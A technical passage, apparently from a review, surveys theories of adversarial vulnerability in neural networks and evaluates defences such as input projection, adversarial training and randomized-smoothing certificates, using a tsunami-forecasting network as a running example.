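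The two papers use "off-manifold" differently, so they disagree less than they seem to. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, the data have no component at all in the missing directions. In that of Haldar and colleagues, each cluster has its own offset along a few of these directions. In the two-sensor example, a would be slightly above b in every event of one class and slightly below it in every event of the other. Training would then give the difference between a and b some weight, whatever that weight was initially. Smaller initial weights help in the first setting but can't do much in the second, as the two sets of experiments found. Both causes can be present in the same network.

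### Grey borders and sharper photographs

Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits to test the effect of raw dimension on real images. A border three pixels wide enlarges an image from 28 × 28 to 34 × 34 pixels, so D rises from 784 to 1,156. (The paper's formula for the increase, 4P² + 2P for a border of width P, gives 42 instead of 372. The correct formula is 4P² + 112P.) Every image gets the same border, so the distances between images and the intrinsic dimension don't change.

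As the border widened, the Euclidean length of the attack needed to defeat the network fell and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. The required change per pixel also fell. Per-pixel attacks on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that uninformative inputs can make a network more fragile, but the cause is unclear because the border also enlarges the network. A four-pixel border raises the number of values entering the first dense layer from 1,568 to 2,592. Many of the extra values depend only on the border, so they are the same for every image, and training can only shift their weights together in one fixed pattern. Apart from that shift, the weights stay near their initial values, as in the setting of Melamed and colleagues. Repeating the test with smaller initial weights in the dense layer would help separate the two explanations.

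A second experiment used photographs of dogs and churches from ImageNet at three resolutions. The neighbour methods gave almost the same intrinsic dimension at all three.

| Pixels per side | Raw dimension | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.88 | 28.93 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 21.87 | 30.08 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.75 | 31.27 |

Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 20 epochs (passes through the data) at each resolution and attacked them with PGD, limiting the change to each pixel. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on clean images, but those trained on higher-resolution images lost more accuracy under attack.

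Resolution changes more than the dimension gap. A fixed limit per pixel allows a perturbation five times as long at 320 pixels as at 64, although its size relative to the image stays about the same. Larger images contain fine detail that smaller ones lack, and a network can learn to rely on it. A filter of fixed width also covers a smaller part of the scene in a larger image. The experiment shows that vulnerability can rise while the estimated d barely changes, but not that the dimension gap caused the rise.

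Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). They trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images, at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels per side. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel at which an attack succeeded on 90% of images. The change needed mostly fell as resolution rose, including for networks with defences.

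The results for CLIP, an image network originally trained on captioned pictures, suggest that raw dimension alone does not explain fragility. Whether higher-resolution images were more vulnerable depends on the measure. On the seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to defeat CLIP fell tenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, but the Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from about 0.15 to 0.29, because there were 39 times as many pixels. Relative to the length of the image, the perturbation shrank by a factor of about three.

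But CLIP first resizes every image to 224 pixels per side, so the network that recognises seeds received the same number of inputs at every resolution. The trend for CLIP must therefore come from the detail in the images, the resizing step or the classifier trained on top. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the overall effect comes from geometry and data or from network architecture.

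### Fragility along the data

Directions outside the data cannot explain every adversarial example. Stutz and co-workers showed in 2019 that although ordinary adversarial examples leave the data surface, others stay on it. They found these by approximating the surface with a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers into an image, and searching over that list instead of over the pixels. They regard these examples as ordinary generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on plausible inputs missing from the training set. Training on such examples improved accuracy on clean images.

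For a tsunami network, an on-manifold adversarial example would be a physically possible earthquake, slightly different from a training event, for which the forecast is badly wrong. No check for implausible station readings would catch it.

Some theory predicts on-manifold errors even when the data leave out almost no directions. Gilmer and co-workers studied two classes of points on concentric spheres. A sphere in D dimensions has intrinsic dimension D − 1, so the only missing direction is the radial one. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. Most of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to any plane through its centre, so the mistakes can't be far from the other points. Even if they all form one round cap, the average distance to the nearest mistake is only about 0.1 (2.33/√500), and an attacker can reach it by moving along the sphere.

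Amsaleg and co-workers proved a related result for classifiers that copy the label of the nearest training example. As the intrinsic dimension around an input rises, a smaller perturbation is enough to make a more distant example the nearest one, because the distances to neighbours become more similar. The hundredth-nearest example is typically about 2.5 times as far away as the nearest in five dimensions, but only about 1.1 times as far in 50.

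In the simulations of Haldar and colleagues, by contrast, networks became more robust as d rose with D fixed at 2,000. Their setup probably explains much of this difference. The cluster centres have a typical length of √d, so raising d also strengthened the signal and moved the classes apart. Amsaleg and co-workers instead compare the perturbation with the distances between neighbours. Neither result shows how a higher intrinsic dimension alone affects a trained network that forecasts a continuous quantity.

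The sphere argument assumes that data are spread evenly, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on images. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with its principal components, and measured its volume as e^(−λD). The average λ for seed classes rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96, so each class fills a rapidly shrinking fraction of the input space as resolution increases. When they put these values into a theorem by Shafahi and co-workers that gives a minimum probability of an adversarial example, the minimum was negative and therefore uninformative. The measurement is rough because the box method needs more images than dimensions, and they had to create most of the images by flipping, rotating and cropping others. Still, it suggests that we can learn little about real photographs from theorems about evenly spread data.

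### The dimpled manifold

In 2021, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed an explanation called the dimpled manifold model. In a three-dimensional analogy, the training images are points on a thin sheet, with cats and dogs mixed across it. According to the model, training first brings the decision boundary close to the sheet, then bends the boundary slightly into dimples, so that it passes just below the cats and just above the dogs. Turning a cat into a dog by moving along the sheet takes a long step, but a tiny step perpendicular to the sheet crosses the boundary. The perturbed image still looks like a cat to a person because it has moved no closer to any real dog.

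The theorem of Melamed and colleagues covers the special case of a flat sheet and a network with one hidden layer. They list curved surfaces as an open problem.

A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and co-workers is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this model. They perturbed images until a network assigned them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified unperturbed images far better than chance. If the perturbations had been meaningless steps away from the data surface, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them. Ilyas and co-workers concluded that the perturbations contain real patterns that help predict the class but that people don't notice.

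Leftover initial weights also make transfer between networks hard to explain. Each network starts from different random weights, so its leftover sensitivity should point in different directions. Yet the patterns that Cui and colleagues computed for one network also worked on others. Networks trained on the same images share the data, the task and often much of their architecture, so one of these is a more likely cause.

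Directions outside the data don't seem to be the whole problem. If they were, projecting every input onto the leading principal components should solve it, but Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that such projections haven't produced the expected robustness in practice. This is a significant concession because three of the four authors had earlier called the dimension gap the root cause.

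### Directions that training corrects too slowly

Their new explanation is based on directions of low variance rather than missing directions. In their example, a classifier must tell birds from insects. Wing length varies a great deal and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak distinguishes the birds in those cases. A network can reach a very low error by using wing length and, to a small extent, the beak, while its decision boundary still passes too close to many examples.

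Gradient descent is slow to correct the weights on low-variance features because the size of each correction depends on how much the feature varies. High-variance directions limit the step size, since larger steps would overshoot along them. For logistic regression and for a two-layer network without activations, the paper proves that the number of steps needed along low-variance directions grows as the square of the ratio of the high standard deviation to the low one. If the sum of two sensors' readings had a standard deviation 100 times that of their difference, training would take about 10,000 times as many steps to correct the weight on the difference as the weight on the sum.

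This may describe the tsunami network better than the theorems about missing directions do. The training inputs to its shared filters probably vary somewhat in every direction, but very little in the differences between neighbouring stations or successive seconds.

The paper's main experiment continues training on clean images. The training loss was near zero after about ten epochs, but measured robustness kept rising for up to 1,000 epochs. With a second-order method, which adjusts the step size to each direction, the MNIST network kept about 80% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier study reported 3.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of ordinary first-order training gave about 60% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for a published network trained on adversarial examples.

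These figures may overstate the networks' robustness because the only attack used was PGD. Very long training can make a network so confident that its loss gradient almost vanishes, and PGD, which follows that gradient, can then miss a nearby adversarial example. PGD also missed most of the weaknesses that AutoAttack found in Johnson and Rim's digit network. Until someone repeats the test with AutoAttack, the slow-learning theory is better supported than the claimed robustness. Networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, also showed no improvement.

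### Tests from 2026

*GeoDetect* (2026) reports that CLIP's embeddings of adversarial images have more of their squared length in directions that embeddings of clean images rarely use. This is consistent with the off-manifold account, but it concerns a late stage of the network. A perturbation could lie within the data subspace at the input and still produce an unusual embedding.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considers the dimension of the set of inputs a network assigns to a class. Across many published image classifiers, searches starting from random images covered a squared distance of about 600 to reach the lowest-dimensional sets and almost zero to reach the highest-dimensional ones. Networks with lower-dimensional sets should therefore be harder to attack. This fits the correlation Fort and colleagues found for noise and image corruptions.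 Neither result directly involves the dimension of the training data.

The most direct test is to insert inputs that never vary. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread out the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and filled the gaps with a constant value. In their main experiment, each original pixel became a 5 × 5 block, so 96% of the pixels were constant. Accuracy on clean images rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, but a PGD attack reduced it to zero. Resetting the inserted pixels in the attacked images to their training value brought accuracy back to 88.11%. Across five attacks, the same reset brought it back to about 82% on average.

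Bai and colleagues' baseline network, trained on ordinary images with no inserted pixels, kept only 0.07% accuracy under PGD, so the original pixels were enough for a successful attack. This contradicts their conclusion that the vulnerability comes almost entirely from the inserted pixels. The attacker also didn't know about the reset and put most of the perturbation into pixels that would later be restored. An attack restricted to the original pixels would be a fairer test. The experiment still shows that an attacker will readily use inputs that never varied in training.

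In some settings the reset didn't help at all, and weight sharing may explain why. Bai and colleagues varied the stride, which is how far the first layer's filters move at each step, and the spacing between original pixels. They note that the reset works less well when the spacing is a multiple of the stride. But it failed completely, with average accuracy of 0.02% or less, in exactly the four settings where the stride is a multiple of the spacing.

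In those settings, each filter weight multiplies either original pixels at every position or inserted pixels at every position. When the inserted value is zero, a weight that multiplies only inserted pixels gets no gradient from the data, and weight decay gradually shrinks it toward zero. The network then barely responds to the inserted pixels, so the attack has to change the original ones, and the reset undoes none of those changes. At other spacings, the same weight multiplies an original pixel at one position and an inserted pixel at the next. The original pixels train the weight, which then applies just as strongly to changes in the inserted pixels. This explanation is inferred from the published accuracies, and measuring the filter weights would test it.

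The tsunami network's filters share weights over time in the same way. A distant station stays still until the first seismic waves arrive, so its earliest samples hardly vary in training. But the filters process those samples with weights they learned from later shaking, so an instrument error in the first few seconds can affect the forecast even though no training record contained motion during that time.

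## Using an estimated subspace to test, filter, train and certify a network

Any error in a station record, such as false motion in its first few seconds, splits into a part u inside an estimated subspace and a remainder w perpendicular to it. Suppose that moving the input within the subspace changes the output by at most a per unit of length, and that moving it along the remainder changes the output by at most b per unit. Adding u first and then w gives

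output change ≤ a‖u‖ + b‖w‖

where the bars denote Euclidean length. The bound holds for perturbations of any size, as long as a and b are valid at every input the perturbation can reach.

### What a search inside the subspace can prove

If a search inside the subspace finds a slightly perturbed record that causes the original network to make a bad forecast, the network is weak, however poorly the analyst estimated the subspace. But if the search finds nothing, perturbations outside the subspace could still cause bad forecasts.

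Suppose that each of the tsunami network's 92,160 input numbers may change by at most 0.01, and that the estimated subspace consists of 16 of them. The part of the change inside the subspace has length at most 0.01 × √16 = 0.04, while the remainder can have length 0.01 × √92,144, or about 3.04. If the output can change by a = 10 per unit of length inside the subspace and b = 0.5 per unit outside it, the inside part can change the output by 0.4 and the remainder by 1.52. A network that adds up the other 92,144 numbers with equal small weights can reach 1.52. If a change of 1 counts as a failure, even a perfect search inside the subspace would miss that network's failure. To prove the tsunami network safe, the analyst must show that b is below about 0.2.

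The remainder matters much less if r limits the total Euclidean length. The largest value of the bound is then r√(a² + b²), which is 10.01r here, compared with 10r for the subspace alone.

For very small perturbations, b is the largest singular value of J(I − P), where P projects onto the subspace. An analyst can find it with the repeated multiplication used earlier for C, removing the part inside the subspace each time. For larger perturbations, b has to bound this singular value for every Jacobian between the original input and the perturbed one. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a valid upper bound on b, and the first layer's norm can be measured only outside the subspace. If that norm were 0.01 and each of the other 16 layers had norm 2, the bound would be about 655, which is too large to be useful. Exact verification software avoids this looseness, but *Randomized Smoothing of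 All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) notes that it takes too much computation for practical networks.

PGD can only give lower limits on a and b. The tests on tsunami records and digits also did not include a search restricted to the remainder, but Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, ran one for a data subspace. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier, they set aside the principal components that explain 99% of the variance, about 620 of 3,072, and confined PGD to the remaining directions. The attack needed roughly four times the per-pixel limit to match ordinary PGD, but it did far better than random noise of the same size.

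The remainder was therefore unsafe, though less sensitive than its dimension would suggest. By the square-root rule, perturbations in a random subspace with 2,452 of the 3,072 dimensions would need to be only about 1.12 times as long as in the full space, although the comparison is rough because the rule applies to Euclidean length. The network's low-variance directions were apparently less harmful than random ones, possibly because Pfrommer and colleagues trained it on noisy images, which discourages strong responses in directions without useful signal.

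### Projecting inputs before the network

A designer can delete the part of the input outside the subspace instead of searching it. If the network always computes f(Px), where P is a fixed orthogonal projection onto the subspace, then any change w perpendicular to the subspace has no effect, however large, because P(x + w) = Px.

In the earlier example of two sensors that always agreed in training, the learned weights were 1.3 and −0.3. Projection replaces both readings with their average. If one sensor reads 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the output error falls from 0.16 to zero. If only the first sensor reads 0.1 too high, the output error falls from 0.13 to 0.05. If both read 0.1 too high, the projection changes nothing and the output is still wrong by 0.1. The projection would also remove any real difference in how the two sites move in a future earthquake.

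For the tsunami network, P could project onto the 612-dimensional subspace spanned by the training events (after subtracting their average). This projection replaces an input with the closest combination of training events, so it would turn a false shift at one receiver into a smaller motion spread over many stations. The result could look more like an earthquake than the original fault did. An operator should therefore also monitor the length of the component that the projection removes, which is large for many faults and zero for an attack confined to the subspace.

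P must also be the same for every record. If the designer recomputed it from each input, as with the LRHE directions, a perpendicular change could alter P, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Projection was a popular defence before anyone had certificates for it. According to Pfrommer and colleagues, Bhagoji and co-workers were the first, in 2018, to project inputs onto the leading principal components before classifying them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already used PCA to detect attacks, by looking for unusually large components along low-variance directions. Such defences and detectors proved weaker than they had first appeared when later evaluations were designed specifically against them. An attacker who knows about a projection can compute gradients through it, so that every step of the search lies in the subspace the network still uses. Tramèr and co-workers also used an adapted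 attack to break a related defence, which kept only an image's largest frequency components to remove attacks on a few pixels.

Generative models can project inputs onto a curved surface, which may fit the data better than a flat subspace but has no fixed set of directions that can be ignored. Suppose a model maps every point in a plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. A perturbation slightly longer than 1 can push an input from the circle to just past the centre, which moves its projection to the opposite side of the circle, a distance of 2.

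The evidence for generative projection is better when it removes noise that the defender added. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a diffusion-model denoiser by Carlini and co-workers as a substantial advance for certified robustness. The guarantee there comes from the added noise, so it doesn't require the denoiser to find the right point on the data surface.

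### Training against computed directions

Limiting a network to fewer directions can also make it more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) trained an image classifier with low-rank weight matrices. A one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 43.39%, compared with 54.96% for the uncompressed network. In one layer, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value was 3.38 with compression and 1.97 without it. Their added penalty, which pushes each layer's singular values towards a common value, raised accuracy under attack from 72.41% to 78.68% in another test, at about 95% compression and with a weaker attack.

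They justify the penalty with a bound on relative sensitivity, the relative output change divided by the relative input change. The bound is the product of these singular-value ratios and similar factors for the activations. It can fail when a matrix deletes part of its input. For example, a matrix that keeps the first of two numbers and deletes the second has a ratio of 1. If the input is (0.01, 1), raising the first number by 0.01 changes the input by 1% but doubles the output, so the relative sensitivity is 100. The same problem affects input projections, because a perturbation that is small compared with the whole record may be large compared with the part the projection keeps.

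Adversarial training deals with the response itself. Before each weight update, PGD searches for a perturbation that raises the error, and the update then lowers the error on the perturbed input. With K search steps, training takes roughly K times as much computation as usual. Johnson and Rim replace the search with a penalty based on the LRHE, and minimise

loss(f(x), y) + λ · [loss(f(x) + γφ₁, c) + loss(f(x) + γφ₂, c) + …]

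Here y is the correct class, c is the class the network currently predicts, and γ is a random number between −1 and 1, redrawn at each update. Each activation layer has one vector φ, which is the same difference used for the input directions ψ, but passed forward through the remaining layers with their activations left out.

Suppose the scores for two classes are 5 and 3, and φ₁ is (−3, 1). With γ = 0.8, the shifted scores are 2.6 and 3.8. The predicted class no longer has the higher score, so the penalty is large. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking φ₁. In Johnson and Rim's examples, output vectors like φ₁ are about 100 times shorter after training.

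Johnson and Rim first motivate the method with a penalty on input steps of a chosen size along the LRHE directions. The version they use shifts the output scores instead, so it never perturbs an input and has no perturbation size. The penalty's strength λ changes at every update. They write that this keeps the penalty and the ordinary loss at roughly the same scale, but their formula sets the penalty to 1% of the ordinary loss.

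An epoch of this training took 12.7 seconds, compared with 5.4 for ordinary training and 110.5 for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps. Each PGD step adds about 2.65 seconds, so the penalty adds about the same time as 2.8 steps. The table shows the percentage of MNIST test images that each network classified correctly under AutoAttack.

| Relative perturbation size | Ordinary training | LRHE penalty | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
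|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17 | 99.27 | 99.19 | 99.20 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.050 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their network matches 3-step training up to a size of 0.020 and 40-step training up to 0.012, but ordinary training does almost as well in that range. Out of 10,000 images, the network trained with the LRHE penalty classifies ten more correctly than the ordinary one at 0.012, and 34 more at 0.020. They chose the network from 25 random starts by validation accuracy, and they acknowledge that margins this small need replication with other seeds.

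The results at larger sizes are better evidence that the penalty works. At 0.100, it raises accuracy by 17 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from 40-step training, in about a ninth of the time. But 3-step training is a better choice at that size, because it raises accuracy by 21 points and takes only slightly longer (an estimated 13.4 seconds per epoch). When the limit applied to each pixel, both PGD networks did better than the LRHE network at every size tested. At a limit of 0.15 per pixel, the LRHE network kept 12.57% accuracy and the 40-step network kept 47.76%.

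Johnson and Rim attribute the weakening to the expansion's locality. The vectors v are fixed at the clean input, while PGD can account for units switching on and off as the input changes. Locality can't be the only reason, because the frozen expansion can be wrong even for arbitrarily small changes. The training objectives also differ. PGD training uses the correct label and, for the comparison networks, perturbations of size 0.075, whereas the LRHE penalty uses neither a label nor a perturbation size. The penalty also reduces the network's response only indirectly, through the output side of the expansion.

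A network can seem robust because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. To check for this, Johnson and Rim tried attacks computed on other networks. With attacks of size 0.075, the LRHE-trained network kept 94.94% accuracy under direct attack, 97.28% under attacks computed on a second LRHE-trained network, and 98.47% under attacks computed on the ordinary network. Direct attacks were the strongest, as expected if the gradients are informative.

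No one has published a test of this penalty on a forecasting network. The tsunami network has no classes, so the penalty would need another form, such as the length of each φ relative to the forecast. It would also need at least 16 of these vectors, compared with seven for the digits, so it would probably add more computation than 2.8 PGD steps. For a first attempt, 3-step PGD training is the safer choice.

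### Certificates from random noise

Both training methods can leave weaknesses that an attack has missed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated region changes the answer. Randomized smoothing provides one for almost any classifier by changing how it is used. It makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common answer.

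Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. Cohen and co-workers proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two classes and p₁ = 0.99, for example, R is 2.33σ. The formula corresponds to the worst case, in which the original classifier's boundary is flat. Noise then crosses the boundary 1% of the time if it lies 2.33σ away. Any other shape of boundary with the same vote shares is at least as safe.

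Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a large network, so the usual calculation uses a lower confidence limit for p₁ and an upper one for p₂, as in the version of the formula in *Position* (2025). If 100,000 noisy copies all received the same answer, the 99.9% lower limit on p₁ would be 0.99993, so R could not exceed about 3.8σ. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. For the tsunami system, it could cover a decision such as whether the wave at gauge 901 will exceed one metre, but not the whole forecast.

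The amount of noise required is a serious problem for a network with this many inputs. Suppose a typical displacement is one metre and the centre wants protection against errors of up to five millimetres in every number. As before, such an error can have a Euclidean length of about 1.52 metres. If 99% of the votes agree, σ must be 1.52/2.33, or about 0.65 metres. The noise in each number is then about 130 times as large as the error it protects against, and about two-thirds as large as a typical displacement.

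*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that no choice of independent, identically distributed noise can remove this limitation. The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the numbers in its input. Independent noise gives this sum a standard deviation of σ√D. Shifting every number by e moves the sum by eD, so a shift of σ/√D per number moves it by one standard deviation. The largest per-number limit that smoothing can certify for every classifier with given vote shares therefore falls as 1/√D.

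*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar result for any noise distribution. To certify a fixed limit on the change to each input number, for every classifier, the noise variance must grow in proportion to D for at least 99% of the numbers. Dividing the Gaussian radius by √D is therefore close to the best smoothing can do. Yang and colleagues extend this limitation to methods that choose a different noise distribution for each input but use only the vote shares. A method that uses more information about the network could avoid it.

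Xia and colleagues state that the Euclidean radius also shrinks as 1/√D, which seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, who find no such dependence. The difference comes from how σ is chosen. If σ per number is fixed, the Euclidean radius doesn't depend on D. The bound that Xia and colleagues cite multiplies 1/√D by the radius of a ball containing most of the noise, and that radius grows as √D when σ is fixed, so the two factors cancel. In their graph, however, they set σ to 1/√D, which keeps the total length of the noise constant, so the certified radius must fall as D grows.

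Xia and colleagues divide an image into two interleaved sub-images, smooth each one separately and average the votes. If the correct class gets a share p of the votes in both halves, the certified radius for two classes is √2·σ·Φ⁻¹(p), or 1.41 times the usual radius for the same share. But each half has less evidence to overcome the noise. For a linear classifier whose evidence is divided equally between the halves, this reduces Φ⁻¹(p) by a factor of √2, which cancels the gain. Xia and colleagues still report better accuracy and larger radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These gains must depend on how real networks handle noise, or on the limit that sampling places on p, and not on the lower dimension alone.

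### Certifying a projected network

Pfrommer and colleagues combine smoothing with a fixed PCA projection. They reduce each input to p coordinates, add noise to those coordinates, reconstruct an image from each noisy copy and classify the image. If smoothing certifies radius R in the p coordinates, the certificate in the original input space covers every change whose part inside the subspace is at most R long. The part outside can have any length. In three dimensions with p = 2, the certified region is an infinitely long cylinder instead of a ball.

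The projection also reduces the noise that reaches the network. With 612 directions and σ = 0.65 metres, the noise has a typical length of 0.65 × √612, or 16 metres, which is about 5% of the record's length. Noise in all 92,160 numbers would have 65% of the record's length. This reduction comes from the projection itself, because adding noise to the full record and then projecting it leaves exactly the same noise in the 612 coordinates. Pfrommer and colleagues' contribution is to show how far the certificate extends in the other directions.

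They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with p = 450 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, with p = 150. Each image in both datasets has 3,072 input values. They measured the volume of the certified region within the range of valid pixel values.

| Data and method | Clean accuracy | Median certified volume (log₁₀) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | −4,377 |
| CIFAR-10, projected smoothing | 85.8% | −3,175 |
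| SVHN, ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | −4,280 |
| SVHN, projected smoothing | 91.4% | −1,578 |

The projected method's certified volume on CIFAR-10 is 10¹²⁰² times as large, but volume exaggerates differences in high dimensions. Stretching a region by a factor of about 2.5 in each of 3,072 directions would increase its volume by a similar amount. The gain could come entirely from the less sensitive directions, and Pfrommer and colleagues found that the radii inside the subspace were similar to those of ordinary smoothing. The certified protection against an attacker who uses the leading principal components is therefore about the same as with ordinary smoothing.

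The certificate is more useful for checking specific faults. The earlier receiver fault, a false one-metre shift, moves the input by 16 metres. If R is 1.52 metres, the certificate covers this fault as long as less than 9.5% of that 16-metre length lies inside the subspace. A random direction would have about 8% of its length there, but a steady shift resembles real ground motion and could easily have more. A single projection gives the exact share.

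Pfrommer and colleagues recommend choosing p so that the components explain between 95% and 99% of the variance. On CIFAR-10, values of p of 300 or more gave similar accuracy for small certified regions. The variance rule could be dangerous for an earthquake warning system, since a rare earthquake may differ from common ones in the directions that explain the last 1%. Forecast errors on held-out data, especially for rare events, are a better guide for choosing p.

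Work since then has made certification faster and more flexible. Standard randomized smoothing typically runs the network tens of thousands of times per input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling in input space with a calculation in a low-dimensional space of probabilities. This reduces the computation per input by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on two small devices. Speed matters for a tsunami warning. The low-dimensional space in this method, however, is not a subspace of the data.

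*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses noise with a different standard deviation for each input number. The certified region extends further along the numbers that receive more noise, while the size of the largest ball inside it depends on the smallest standard deviation. A designer could add less noise to the stations that the forecast relies on most, but this would give less protection against errors there. Changing the noise from one record to the next is riskier. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which optimised the noise separately for each input, produced invalid certificates.

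Discarding implausible noisy copies can also invalidate a certificate, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, because the total number of votes then depends on the input. A fixed projection or denoiser applied after the noise leaves the certificate valid, since it treats every copy in the same way wherever the input lies.

In their simplest example, the input is the single number −0.1, σ is 1, and the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1. Copies below −1 are assigned to one class and those above 1 to the other. The first class gets 57.6% of the kept copies, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. That is too large, because the predicted class changes at zero, only 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total changes the shares to 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula then gives exactly 0.1.

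Khilji and colleagues prove that the usual formula remains valid without correction if the filter accepts a convex set of inputs, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs also lies in the set. A filter that requires every reading to stay within the instrument's range accepts a convex set, but one that accepts only records near a curved data surface generally does not. For some non-convex filters, a limit on the variance of the surviving copies gives a valid certificate. On one image classifier, this method certified more images than counting the discarded copies did.

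### A procedure for a network with many sensors

The following order of steps suits the tsunami network or any similar system. It separates choosing a subspace from testing whether that subspace is useful.

1. **Define failure first.** Fix the units, the largest tolerable output error and the perturbations to be considered, including a relative size, a limit per number and a list of sensor faults. Changing the units later would change every subspace.
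2. **Separate the data by event.** All windows and noisy copies of one earthquake belong in the same set. For the tsunami network, use the 613 training events to estimate the subspaces, half of the 346 held-back events to choose their dimensions, and the other half only for the final results. Collect real station noise from quiet periods and divide it in the same way.
3. **Estimate the data subspace.** Run PCA on the training events and measure how much of each held-out event falls outside the result. Choose the dimension from the effect on forecasts as well as the variance explained. Report the intrinsic dimension separately, with the neighbourhood sizes used.
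4. **Estimate the sensitivity subspaces.** Compute the leading singular directions of the Jacobian at each event and the leading eigenvectors of the average matrix C. Repeat the average on two halves of the training events and report the largest angle between the results. If LRHE directions are of interest, measure their angles to the Jacobian's directions too.
5. **Search everywhere with equal effort.** For each test event, run PGD three times with the same limits, number of steps and number of restarts: over the full input, inside the subspace and outside it. Start the outside search afresh instead of reusing the remainder of a full attack. Run the original network on every result.
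6. **Add random controls.** Repeat the inside search in at least 20 random subspaces of the same dimension per event. Then use random subspaces that are as smooth over time and as correlated between stations as the estimated one. If the estimated subspace beats only the first kind, the network may simply be sensitive to slow drift. When removing directions from an attack, report results both with and without restoring the original length.
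7. **Test ordinary faults directly.** Remove each station and each pair of stations, insert false shifts and add recorded noise. These tests need no subspace. Comparing their results with the projections of the same faults shows whether the subspace could have predicted the damage.
8. **Test any defence as part of the system.** After adding a projection or retraining, recompute the sensitive directions and attack the complete system, with gradients passing through the projection. If the centre averages 25 networks, attack the average. Report the loss of accuracy on clean records, particularly for rare and very large earthquakes.
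9. **Report proofs and failed searches separately.** For every search, give the median and the worst output change across events, the share of squared length inside the subspace, and the number of steps and restarts. A successful attack is a lower limit on the possible damage. Only a certificate or a valid bound on both a and b is an upper limit, and it should come with its region, its confidence level and the exact system it covers. If none of 173 test events fails, the failure rate under that particular test could still be as high as 1.7% (3/173, at 95% confidence).
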